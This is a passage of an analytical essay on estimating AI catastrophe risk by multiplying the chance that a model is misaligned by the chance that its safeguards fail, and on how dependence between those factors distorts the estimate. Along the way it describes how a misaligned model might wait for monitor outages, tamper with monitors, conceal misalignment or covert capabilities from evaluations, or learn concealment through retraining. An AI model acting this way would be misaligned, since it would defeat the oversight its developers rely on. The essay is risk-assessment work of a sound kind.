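In the two-state example, each standard deviation is about 15%, so the bound is 20% × 20% = 4%. A tighter version takes the square root of E[p²] × E[q²] and gives exactly 2.5% here, because p and q are perfectly correlated. Both bounds require the forecaster to state how uncertain each factor is. Forecasts such as Carlsmith's 40% and 65% are single numbers, so readers can't calculate either bound from them.

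They also show that if an assessor is 95% confident that channel A fails on fewer than one in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that channel B's probability of imperfection is below one in 100, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 10 million. The assessor multiplies the two bounds and adds the two 5% doubts, which is valid however strongly the two beliefs depend on each other.

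This is less reassuring than it sounds. The average probability of failure could still be as high as 5%, because the same evidence allows a 5% chance that A always fails and B is imperfect. If the assessor can also be certain that the two numbers don't exceed one in 1,000 and one in 10, the average is at most one in 100,000. For a catastrophe, the risk in the cases outside the confidence level matters more than the confidence level itself. In the two-state example, the estimator can be at least 80% confident that the risk is no more than one in a million, but the remaining 20% raises the expected risk to 2.5%.

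### Cautious assumptions and new evidence

A bound that is cautious before any evidence comes in may not stay cautious afterwards. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examined what happens when an assessor adopts Littlewood and Rushby's assumptions and then watches the two channels operate. In one example, the assessor starts with a 50% credence that channel B is perfect. In 5,000 tests, A fails once and B works every time. Under the cautious assumption, an imperfect B would have failed when A did, so the assessor must conclude that B is certainly perfect.

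Popov calls the cautious model brittle for this reason. The assumption that an imperfect channel always fails with A was harmless for setting an upper limit on the risk. But it is false, and an assessor who uses it to learn from evidence will reach false conclusions. Someone estimating AI risk who cautiously sets the second factor to 100% would face the same problem. If a misaligned model were certain to cause a catastrophe, a single deployment without one would prove the model aligned.

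He also proved that beliefs which start out independent may not remain so, even if neither channel fails. To see why in the case of AI, suppose that for a certain developer p and q are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of each other. The developer then trains and deploys one model, and no catastrophe follows. That result counts most heavily against the state in which both numbers are 90%, where a catastrophe had an 81% chance. The credence in that state falls from 25% to about 6%. Each factor now averages 39%, and their product is 15%, which is higher than the true risk of 11% for the developer's next model, if it is made the same way. Multiplication was correct only before the first deployment, so an estimator has to check for covariance again whenever new evidence bears on both factors at once.

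### What carries over to an AI model

When the theorem is applied to AI, the model takes the place of channel B and its safeguards take the place of channel A. A catastrophe of the relevant kind requires both a misaligned model and a failure of the safeguards. If the theorem's assumptions hold and the estimator knows both numbers, the probability of such a catastrophe is at most P(misaligned) × P(safeguards fail).

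Some of the assumptions hold fairly well. Misalignment settled by the end of training is a global property, like a flaw in channel B, and every copy of the model shares it. It is also reasonable to make the worst-case assumption that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe whenever the safeguards fail. But the property has to be misalignment itself, not failure to pass an alignment assessment. Littlewood and Rushby make the same point about formal proofs. A program with a valid proof of correctness can still fail if the specification is wrong.

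An aligned model is not perfect in their sense, since it can still make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by replacing perfection with quasi-perfection, a failure probability below some tiny number ε. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

where pB is now the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect. For a reactor that faces about 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of one in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failures at all. A model with 100 million uses would need an ε of one in 10 billion for the same assurance, far too small to establish by testing.

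Context-dependent misalignment fits the theorem less well, because it varies between occasions. Suppose 1% of a model's tasks are unusually complicated. On those tasks the model misbehaves half the time and its monitor misses half of the misbehaviour, while on all other tasks both figures are 0.1%. The averages are about 0.6% each, and multiplying them gives roughly one in 28,000. But the model misbehaves and the monitor misses it on about one task in 400. As with any two fallible channels that are both more likely to fail on the same demands, an estimator who knows both averages exactly must still account for the covariance term.

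The supporting evidence is also much weaker for AI. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for channel B, but only because engineers can keep the channel simple and check it with formal proofs. In the AI version, the claim of perfection applies to the model, which is by far the most complicated part of the system. They think random testing can support failure probabilities for channel A down to about one in 10,000 if the tests have the same mix of cases as real operation and the testers can reliably recognise a failure. The first condition is less likely to hold if the model can tell tests from real use, and the second if it hides what it is doing.

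Littlewood and Rushby's analysis of unnecessary reactor shutdowns resembles the two-factor split even more closely. The rate of such shutdowns from channel B is at most the probability that B is imperfect (the first factor) multiplied by its failure rate if it is imperfect (the second). They suggest that an assessor's beliefs about the two may be independent, and ask why the failure rate should depend on the probability of imperfection. One possible reason is that a careless development process could leave both more flaws and worse ones. Similarly, an AI developer's mistakes in training could make misalignment both more likely and more dangerous.

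### A faulty system that chooses when to fail

The most serious difference is that a misaligned model may be able to choose when to fail, probe the monitor for weaknesses or tamper with it. In the reactor, demands arise from events in the plant, and the flaw in channel B has no influence over which demand comes next or whether channel A is working at the time. Step 3 of the proof depends on this lack of influence.

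Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a misaligned model would make one serious attempt to cause harm, and a monitor stops every attempt except during outages, which take up one hour in 1,000. An attempt at a random hour has a 0.1% chance of falling in an outage, so the product is 10% × 0.1% = 0.01%. But the monitor is down for about nine hours a year, so a model that can recognise an outage and is willing to wait for one will almost certainly succeed within the year. The risk is then close to 10%, about a thousand times the product.

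Both numbers in this example are known. The credence is 10%, and the monitor is down 0.1% of the time. Their product is wrong because 0.1% is the probability that the monitor is down at a random moment, while the identity requires the probability that it is down when a misaligned model acts. Setting aside a probability C for shared faults wouldn't fix this, because the monitor and the model's training may have no fault in common.

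The same dispute has come up over terrorism. *How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), which Cox co-wrote, challenges the claim that a kind of conditional probability assessment developed for natural hazards and engineered systems works equally well for terrorist attacks. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker might look for the weakest building in a city.

The remedy is to estimate the conditional probability directly. Testers can instruct a model to get past the monitor, let it choose its own time and method, and count how often it succeeds. This success rate can serve as the second factor to the extent that the test model tries as hard as a misaligned model would and knows as much about the monitor. If the test model doesn't know about the outages, the test will make the safeguards look about as good as the 0.1% figure does.

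A developer could also try to build a monitor that might be perfect, since a model gains nothing by waiting if the monitor has no weak moments. If we cautiously assume that a misaligned model always gets past an imperfect monitor, the risk is at most the probability that the model is misaligned and the monitor is imperfect. Neither condition changes from one occasion to the next, so the model's timing doesn't affect this bound, provided that the model can't alter the monitor. With a 10% chance of a misaligned model and a 20% chance of an imperfect monitor, the bound is 2% if the two are independent and at most 10% if they are not.

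Littlewood and Rushby also recommend simple monitors for complex systems, but they warn that a monitor is only as good as the property it checks. In 1997 a monitoring system on American Airlines Flight 903 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The plane had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. A rule like this matches the real danger better on some occasions than on others, so Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers should measure how often the match fails rather than claim that it is perfect. A rule for recognising harmful actions by an AI model would have to cover far more situations than a limit on roll rates.

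## Where does dependence between the factors go unnoticed?

The link between the two factors is usually something unstated in both estimates, such as a shared assumption or a test the model has already passed. Most overlooked links in AI estimates probably make both factors high together, so multiplying separate estimates understates the risk, though a few links have the opposite effect and lead to an overstatement.

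### A premise behind both factors

Claim 1 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the report defines covert capabilities as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on "to evaluate and mitigate model behavior". Evaluation supplies much of the evidence for the first factor, and mitigation largely determines the second, so a model with this ability would make both estimates unreliable.

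The explainer calls Claim 1 the most important in the report. Much of the remaining argument is that Anthropic would have expected to see signs of a certain kind of misalignment and has seen none. For example, earlier models showed no severe pervasive misalignment, but this is reassuring only if they could not have hidden it. Anthropic also expects to notice at least one of a misaligned model's repeated attempts to do harm, which assumes that the model can't hide them all. According to Mowshowitz, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. He agrees, and adds that he wouldn't have high assurance even if they had no such capabilities, because he sees other routes to disaster.

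The invented numbers used earlier for Anthropic's ratings can show the size of the effect. In that example, four lines of evidence lowered the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment to 2.7%. Suppose the two strongest, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment, are worthless if the models have strong covert capabilities. With only the other two, at odds of 2:3 each, the probability is then 31%. Suppose also that safeguards let through 10% of the harm if Claim 1 is true and 80% if it is false, and that "unlikely" again means 20%.

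| | Credence | Probability of misalignment | Unmitigated fraction | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim 1 is true | 80% | 2.7% | 10% | 0.27% |
| Claim 1 is false | 20% | 31% | 80% | 25% |
| Average | | 8.3% | 24% | 5.1% |

Someone who averages each factor separately and multiplies gets 8.3% × 24% = 2%, less than half of the correct 5.1%. But people usually treat a premise they have already argued for as true instead of averaging over it, which here gives 0.27%, 19 times too low. Nearly all of the 5.1% comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false, so better evidence about Claim 1 would help more than refining the estimate of either factor.

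The probability of misalignment is higher in the second row only because the evidence against it is weaker there. Covert capabilities needn't make a model more likely to have bad aims. Someone estimating the risk who looks only for physical causes that could make both factors worse would therefore miss this link.

Anthropic relied on similar premises before August. Its February *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment. In its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe that the model's deception capabilities reached the level of "invalidating our evidence", although it had seen earlier versions actively obfuscate in rare cases. METR's review of the 2025 pilot also cites limited capability both as a reason to think that hidden misaligned reasoning is unlikely and as a reason to think that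 the risk is low.

The premise is also becoming harder to defend. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. As that happens, both factors should go up, and a developer that revises only its estimate of the safeguards will have corrected only one of them.

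### When the evidence for the premise is circular

Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models do badly at several things that covert action requires: reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act. Mowshowitz objects that this evidence comes from evaluations, and that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them. Other evidence in the report partly reassures him.

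*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of circularity in a checklist of doubts that a developer should investigate. Its example is an evaluation that supports a claim that AI systems lack some ability, but whose designers assumed this from the start.

The tests for the two factors depend on each other. Tests for misalignment are informative if the model has no covert capabilities, and tests for covert capabilities are informative if the model is aligned, since an aligned model would have no reason to hide what it can do. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and, independently, a 20% chance of having covert capabilities. There is a test for each, and both work perfectly except on a model that is misaligned and has covert capabilities, which passes both.

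| | Before testing | After two clean results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned, no covert capabilities | 72% | 97.3% |
| Aligned, covert capabilities | 18% | 0% |
| Misaligned, no covert capabilities | 8% | 0% |
| Misaligned, covert capabilities | 2% | 2.7% |

The credence that the model is misaligned falls from 10% to 2.7%, and the credence that it has covert capabilities falls from 20% to 2.7%. Each test looks like a success when reported separately. But the probability of the dangerous combination has risen from 2% to 2.7%, because the tests have ruled out only the cases where the model has one property without the other. Multiplying the two new credences gives 0.07%, which is 37 times too low.

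As the example shows, two clean results shouldn't count as two independent reasons for confidence when the same model would defeat both tests. Real tests are less lopsided than the ones in the example, and a model would need much more than a little skill at hiding to deceive every tester.

### Can a developer mitigate what it failed to detect?

Claim 6 of the August report is that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Mowshowitz disagrees. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to find it despite all its checks, so he thinks the company is unlikely to have mitigated it. He says Anthropic doesn't take seriously enough how wrong its picture of the world would have to be in that case.

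The second factor is conditional on the model being misaligned, so here it must also be conditional on training, testing and early use all having failed to expose the misalignment. Safeguards that rely on similar ways of detecting problems should therefore get less credit than usual.

Anthropic's wording partly addresses Mowshowitz's concern, since "somewhat likely" is weaker than its rating for other kinds of misalignment, and he grants that this is not very likely. Limits on what a model can access also work even when nobody suspects the model. Real use lasts much longer than a test, so a problem that testers missed may come to light before it does much damage.

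It is harder to judge how much weaker the wording should be. In the earlier illustration, an unmitigated fraction of 30% put the risk from pervasive misalignment at 0.6%. If Mowshowitz is right and the fraction is more like 90%, that risk is 1.8%, and the total covered risk rises from 2.6% to 3.8%.

According to the explainer *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's reasoning for Claim 6 rests less on its ability to mitigate the harm than on how unlikely the misalignment is. Claim 3 already covers that probability. If the low probability also improves the rating for mitigation, the same evidence lowers the product twice.

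### When a shared cause makes a product too cautious

People who build safety cases also multiply probabilities, but for them a shared cause usually has the opposite effect. Barrett and colleagues work through part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more, and shutting down the model within another day.

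Counting the supporting assumptions, there are seven components, to which they assign hypothetical confidences between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gives about 17%. They note that the components aren't fully independent, because the same budget, team and research insights may support detection, revision and shutdown. A well-funded team would probably do all three well. If the link were strong enough, the true confidence could be as high as 60%, the figure for the weakest component, so 17% may be too pessimistic.

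Every component has to work in the safety case, while a two-factor estimate gives the probability that two protections both fail. Two protections might each have a 90% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that both work is 81% and the chance that both fail is 1%. If they always work or fail together, those chances are 90% and 10%. Wrongly assuming independence in that case makes the estimate that both work slightly too low, which is cautious, but it makes the estimate that both fail ten times too low. Someone used to thinking of multiplication as the cautious choice could easily treat it as cautious in a two-factor estimate too.

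The relative error in the chance of joint failure also grows as the components improve. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in the whole argument would require about 99.3% in each of the seven components. They get almost the same figure whether they multiply the confidences or add up the doubts, so at that level dependence hardly affects the chance that everything works. But if two protections each have a 0.7% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is about 0.005% if they are independent and up to 0.7% if they aren't, which is more than 140 times as much.

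One suggestion is to give extra credit to two lines of support that rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. For an AI model, this would favour pairing a behavioural test with a safeguard that would still work if the model had fooled the testers.

### What happens to the second factor when a model passes a test

A test that removes the easily detected misaligned models changes the mix of those that remain. In another invented example, a training process produces an aligned model 90% of the time, an openly misaligned model 9% of the time, and a model that conceals its misalignment 1% of the time. If deployed, an openly misaligned model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that conceals its misalignment has a 30% chance. A test catches 99% of the openly misaligned models but only 10% of those that conceal their misalignment, and every aligned model passes.

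| Out of 100,000 models | Trained | Pass the test | Catastrophes if all are deployed | Catastrophes among those that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Openly misaligned | 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Concealed misalignment | 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 270 |
| Total | 100,000 | 90,990 | 390 | 271 |

Before the test, the credence that a model is misaligned is 10%, the second factor is 390 ÷ 10,000 = 3.9%, and the risk is 0.39%. After a pass, the credence falls to 990 ÷ 90,990 = 1.1%, but the second factor rises to 271 ÷ 990 = 27% because ten in eleven of the remaining misaligned models are concealed. The risk is now 0.30%, only a little lower than before.

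An estimator who updates the credence but keeps the old second factor will get 1.1% × 3.9% = 0.04%, a seventh of the correct figure. This mistake is easy to make when two teams share the work. The alignment team sees a clean result and lowers its number. The security team estimated the harm from a typical misaligned model a month ago, and the good news gives it no obvious reason to revisit that estimate.

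This test catches 90% of all misaligned models but prevents only 31% of the catastrophes. The 10% catch rate for concealed misalignment matters most. Raising it to 50% would reduce the risk of catastrophe from a model that passes to 0.17%, while catching every case of open misalignment would leave that risk at 0.30%.

The main disagreement in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerned the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, or how reliably it would reveal any misalignment. Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's view that models' awareness of being evaluated only partly undermines such assessments. He expects this awareness to undermine them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. If he is right, a developer who measures sensitivity on harmless faults will overestimate it for the models that account for most of the risk.

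Retraining the models that fail can make the risk higher than if there were no test. So far, the example has assumed that the 9,010 models that fail are dropped. Suppose the developer instead retrains all of them until they pass, which makes 90% of them aligned and teaches the other 10% to conceal their misalignment. Then 1,801 of the 100,000 models that pass are concealing misalignment, and the risk is 0.54%, compared with 0.39% with no test. In this example, testing and retraining increase the risk if more than about 4% of the retrained models learn to conceal their misalignment. Nobody knows the real share, but an estimator can at least find out whether the developer trained the model after it failed an earlier version of the test.

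### Capability

Greater capability usually raises the second factor, because a more capable misaligned model can do more harm, but it may raise the first factor too. Mowshowitz expects tipping points, because a model that can judge the odds has little reason to try a harmful strategy until it might work. People also tend to hold back when failure would be irreversible or would reveal who they are, often until they are cornered or have overwhelming evidence in their favour. On this view, a weaker model might behave well partly because it predicts that misbehaving would fail, and a more capable successor might start misbehaving without any change in its goals.

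Greater capability is much more certain to raise the second factor, the harm from a misaligned model, than the first, the probability of misalignment. Its effect on the first depends partly on how misalignment is defined. If the weaker model already counts as misaligned, greater capability only makes its misalignment more dangerous. If a model counts as misaligned only when it would act badly in its actual circumstances, as in Carlsmith's premise 3, greater capability raises both factors. It could also lower the first, since a more capable model may understand more accurately what its developers want.

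Capability makes the two factors covary only when the estimator is unsure how capable the model is or averages over several models. An estimator who knew a model's exact capability could estimate both factors at that level and multiply them. But the August report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), expresses less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than earlier reports did in theirs, because the company's most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

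Suppose that a new model is equally likely to be moderately or highly capable. A moderately capable model has a 2% chance of being misaligned and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. For a highly capable model, the figures are 10% and 30%. The average risk is 1.5%, while the product of the averages, 6% × 16%, is just under 1%.

An outdated estimate would cause a larger error. If the new model is highly capable, the risk is 10% × 30% = 3%. An estimator who updates the first factor but takes the second from the last model gets 10% × 2% = 0.2%, which is 15 times too low. Developers have some reason to reuse old evidence, because tests take time. Mowshowitz notes that when Anthropic reviews a model before internal use, most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of it. He dislikes this but admits that avoiding it would be expensive.

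Part of the concern about future models is that this gap will widen. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) quotes a researcher who expects that models smarter than their developers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Such a model would be more dangerous, and its clean test results would be weaker evidence that it is aligned.

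### The developer's competence and haste

The same company usually trains the model and builds its safeguards. If it is careless or rushed, both may suffer, so multiplying separate estimates again tends to understate the risk. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, an older attempt to map the risks, explicitly includes haste. In its model, faster AI progress makes misalignment more likely, and faster progress also makes control harder.

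Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents aren't direct evidence of a link between poor operational security and alignment problems, even though the company blamed them on both. A model can break into a real system during a test only if it tries to and a security lapse gives it access. Any such incident would therefore involve both faults, even if they were completely unrelated across the company's work.

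The search for the incidents is better evidence. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It relied on an AI agent's search, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A fourth incident, from January, turned up in that set in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in a first pass, and found nothing else as serious. So haste did weaken one safeguard until Anthropic found the gap and searched again.

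Anthropic has drawn a similar inference about itself. The Next Web reports that after finding that filters against biological weapons had been off in conversations with contractors, the company said this "leads us to believe that there is an increased likelihood" of similar unknown issues. It also raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from very low to low, because the filters were already off then. The gap was evidence about how reliably the company notices its own mistakes, even though it had nothing to do with misalignment.

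Suppose we are 80% confident that a developer is careful. If it is careful, the chance of a misaligned model is 2%, and the chance of catastrophe given a misaligned model is 5%. If it is careless, those chances are 10% and 30%. An outsider then finds an unrelated security gap, which had a 10% chance of existing at a careful developer and a 50% chance at a careless one. This discovery raises our credence that the developer is careless from 20% to 56%.

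| | Before the gap | After the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average chance of a misaligned model | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Average chance of catastrophe given one | 10% | 19% |
| Product of the averages | 0.36% | 1.2% |
| Correct risk | 0.68% | 1.7% |

The gap in the developer's security should also raise our estimate of the probability that the model is misaligned. If the security team revises its number and the alignment team leaves its own at 3.6%, the product is 0.68%, well short of 1.7%.

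Who finds the gap also matters, because a careless developer may never notice its own mistakes. A developer that finds and publishes its mistakes gives some evidence of care. Mowshowitz was, on balance, moderately reassured by the August report because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

### The decision to deploy

The first factor includes deployment, and developers decide whether to deploy a model partly by how dangerous they think it is. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally. Such caution makes the most dangerous models less likely to reach users. A harm estimate covering all trained models will then be too high for the ones developers deploy.

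Commercial pressure has the opposite effect. The most capable models are the most valuable, so a developer may be keener to deploy them and drop the weaker ones. The two effects can cause errors in opposite directions even when the first factor is the same. Suppose 10% of trained models are misaligned. Half of these are highly capable and have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed, while the other half are weaker and have a 2% chance. The average chance for a misaligned model, if deployed, is 21%.

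| Developer's policy | Misaligned and deployed | Harm given deployment | Correct risk | Product using 21% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploys all the weaker models and a fifth of the highly capable ones | 6% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Deploys all the highly capable models and a fifth of the weaker ones | 6% | 34% | 2% | 1.3% |

A cautious developer can respond only to the dangers it perceives, so a model that hides its capabilities gets through a cautious policy as easily as a harmless one. The policy may then remove only the models whose dangers are obvious, much as a test removes only the openly misaligned ones.

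The estimate also depends on what counts as deployment. According to Novara Media, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that holding a model back from public release while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe". Model 2 is in use inside the company, where several of the August report's eight routes to catastrophe begin. If one team records a model as "not released" and sets the first factor close to zero, while the second factor covers only harm to outside customers, the product of the two factors will leave out most of what the model could do.

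### When visible misalignment lowers the risk

People tend to act on misalignment they can see, which lowers the harm that follows. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, an essay about making AI developers pay for the risks they take, assumes that a system will come off the market once its misalignment has shown up in a non-catastrophic way. More obvious misalignment therefore leaves the model less time to cause something worse.

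Suppose a misaligned model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in each month of use, or about 22% over a year. If half of all misaligned models show their misalignment in harmless ways and the developer withdraws them after one month, the average chance across misaligned models falls to about 12%. An estimator who assumes a full year of use for every misaligned model overstates the risk by a factor of nearly two.

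Developers can also be cautious before anything goes wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic at first made only limited internal use of Model 2, in places with better controls. If a developer is most cautious with the models it trusts least, models with weaker evidence of alignment will tend to have stronger safeguards.

The essay's assumption is too strong for minor faults. Anthropic still uses models with known misalignment because it thinks the expected harm is low. A developer is more likely to withdraw a model after it causes a serious incident, provided people survive the incident and trace it to the model. Models that conceal their misalignment mostly avoid withdrawal, so they will make up a larger share of the models still in use after a year.

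A developer that withdraws a model will probably train a replacement. The essay leaves the risk from any modified version to a separate assessment, which works for an estimate that covers one model. An estimate that covers the developer's models over several years has to include the replacement. If retraining has only taught the replacement to hide the fault, the visible failure will have made the next model more dangerous.

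## How far does the estimate move when the structure changes?

Two people can agree on both factors and still reach very different risk estimates if they combine the numbers differently. The result depends on how strongly the factors are linked, how many factors there are, how the estimator averages over uncertainty, and what the product leaves out. The examples below change one of these at a time. Their numbers are invented unless a source is named.

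### Strength of dependence

In the earlier two-state example, each factor could take only two values. Estimators are more often unsure over a wide range, such as "about 1%, give or take a factor of three". The lognormal distribution, a bell curve for the logarithm of a quantity, conveniently describes this kind of uncertainty. "Threefold" uncertainty here means that moving one standard deviation from the median on the log scale multiplies or divides it by three.

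Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the natural logarithms of p and q, and let ρ be the correlation between those logarithms. Then

E[pq] / (E[p]E[q]) = exp(ρ × s₁ × s₂)

This follows from the formula for a lognormal average, exp(μ + s²/2), where μ is the mean of the logarithm and s its standard deviation. The logarithm of pq has variance s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂. Dividing the average of pq by the product of the separate averages cancels everything except half of the last term, which leaves a factor of exp(ρs₁s₂).

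The table shows the ratio of the true risk to the product of the averages when both factors are equally uncertain. For threefold uncertainty, s is ln 3, or about 1.1. If ρ is 0.5, the ratio is exp(0.5 × 1.1 × 1.1) = 1.8. For tenfold uncertainty, s is about 2.3, and the ratio at the same ρ is 14.

| Correlation ρ | Threefold | Fivefold | Tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
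| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 13 | 201 |

An estimator who knows both factors to within a factor of three can ignore a weak correlation without much error. With tenfold uncertainty in both, even a correlation of 0.25 makes the product almost four times too low. Reducing the uncertainty in just one factor helps a lot. With threefold uncertainty in one and tenfold in the other, a correlation of 0.5 makes the product 3.5 times too low.

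The right-hand column is often wrong, however, because a lognormal distribution allows values above 1, which a probability can't have. Suppose each factor has a median of 1% and tenfold uncertainty. The lognormal then gives each factor a 2.3% chance of being above 100%, and these impossible values account for 62% of the factor's average. If we cap both factors at 100%, the ratio at ρ = 0.5 drops from 14 to about 3. The 14 would be roughly right only for medians of about one in 100,000 or less. With threefold uncertainty around a median of 1%, hardly any of the distribution lies above 100%, so the ratio of 1.8 is still about right.

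Since pq is never larger than p or q, its average can't exceed the average of either one. The ratio of the average of pq to the product of the two averages therefore can't exceed one divided by the larger average, so a higher figure must be a mistake. If either factor averages 10%, the product of the averages can be at most ten times too low.

The two separate distributions do not determine the correlation ρ. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) plots three joint distributions that have different correlations but are built from the same two separate distributions. An alignment team and a security team could therefore each describe their own uncertainty perfectly, and the risk would still be unknown without ρ.

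### Three factors instead of two

Anthropic's August formula has three factors for each type of misalignment. We can see the effect of a third factor by adding one to the two-state example. Each factor is 0.1% if the developer's safety methods work (90% likely) and 50% if they don't (10% likely), so each still averages 5.09%.

| Number of factors | Product of separate averages | Correct risk | Ratio |
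| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 0.26% | 2.5% | 10 |
| Three | 0.013% | 1.25% | 95 |
| Four | 0.0007% | 0.63% | 930 |

With three factors, multiplying the averages understates the risk about 95 times. Each new factor divides the product of the averages by about 20 but only halves the correct risk, because nearly all the risk comes from the bad state, where the factor is 50%. Someone who splits an estimate into more factors to be careful will therefore make it worse, unless each new number assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Here, the correct factors are 5.09%, 49% and 50%.

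Adding a third factor leaves the ratio at 10 if that factor is unrelated to the other two. The number of linked pairs matters more than the number of factors. Going from two linked factors to three raises the number of pairs from one to three. In the lognormal formula, with threefold uncertainty and correlations of 0.5, this raises the ratio from 1.8 to 1.8³, or about 6.

Nuclear engineers have worked out similar figures for components whose failure rates are estimated from the same data. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from a research institute for the power industry, considers rates whose 95th percentile is about three times the median. If an accident requires two such components to fail, the correlation between their estimated rates changes the plant's total risk by less than 10% as long as such accidents make up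 less than about 18% of the total. If an accident requires three to fail, the limit is about 3%.

In several plant models that EPRI surveyed, the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. A plant model adds up many routes to an accident, and most of them may involve no correlated components. The correlation could have a larger effect on a two-factor AI estimate, because its only route to harm consists entirely of the two factors that may be correlated.

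EPRI prefers to simulate the plant many times, drawing one failure rate in each run and using it for every similar component. Someone estimating AI risk can do the same by first drawing a state of the world, then setting every factor to its value in that state.

With three factors, the correlations between pairs may not be enough to determine the risk. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* argues more generally that risk managers need to look beyond linear correlation. Suppose each factor is either 50% or zero, and four cases are equally likely: all three are 50%, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Every pair is uncorrelated, but all three factors are 50% in a quarter of cases, compared with an eighth if they were independent. The risk is therefore 3.1% instead of 1.6%.

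### Which average to use

The choice of average can matter as much as dependence. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), a contest entry, is the clearest example. It put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 1.6%, assuming somebody invents AGI. Most people in the field, including those whose answers Bates used, gave much higher figures.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain into six conditional questions, such as how likely an AGI with access to powerful resources is to disempower nearly all of humanity. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. When asked for the overall risk directly, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

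Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each was the product of six answers, one to each question, with a respondent picked at random separately for each question. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations.

About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. The spread is lopsided because one low answer can make the whole forecast low, and multiplying by a high answer can't raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change the result.

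The 1.6% is the geometric mean of these forecasts, which Bates calculated using odds and converted back to a probability. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, which gives very low values much more influence than they have in an arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%, six times as high.

A reader objected that someone deciding what to bet, or how much to spend on prevention, needs the arithmetic mean. The rules of probability support this, because the overall risk is the arithmetic average of the risks in each possible world, weighted by our credence in that world. If we treat the artificial forecasts as possible worlds, the overall risk can't be 1.6%. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of them, so those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% ≈ 2.7% to the overall risk.

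The same reader gave an example with coins. You win if two coins both land heads. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with each equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

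Bates replied that there are sound reasons to prefer the geometric mean of odds for data of this kind, but conceded that the case for the arithmetic mean was also reasonable. He said the main claim was about the spread of worlds, which any single average hides. He compared it to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is really 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. The sensible response is to find out who did the wiring, because an owner facing the 50% risk should sell or rewire, while one facing the 1% risk need do very little.

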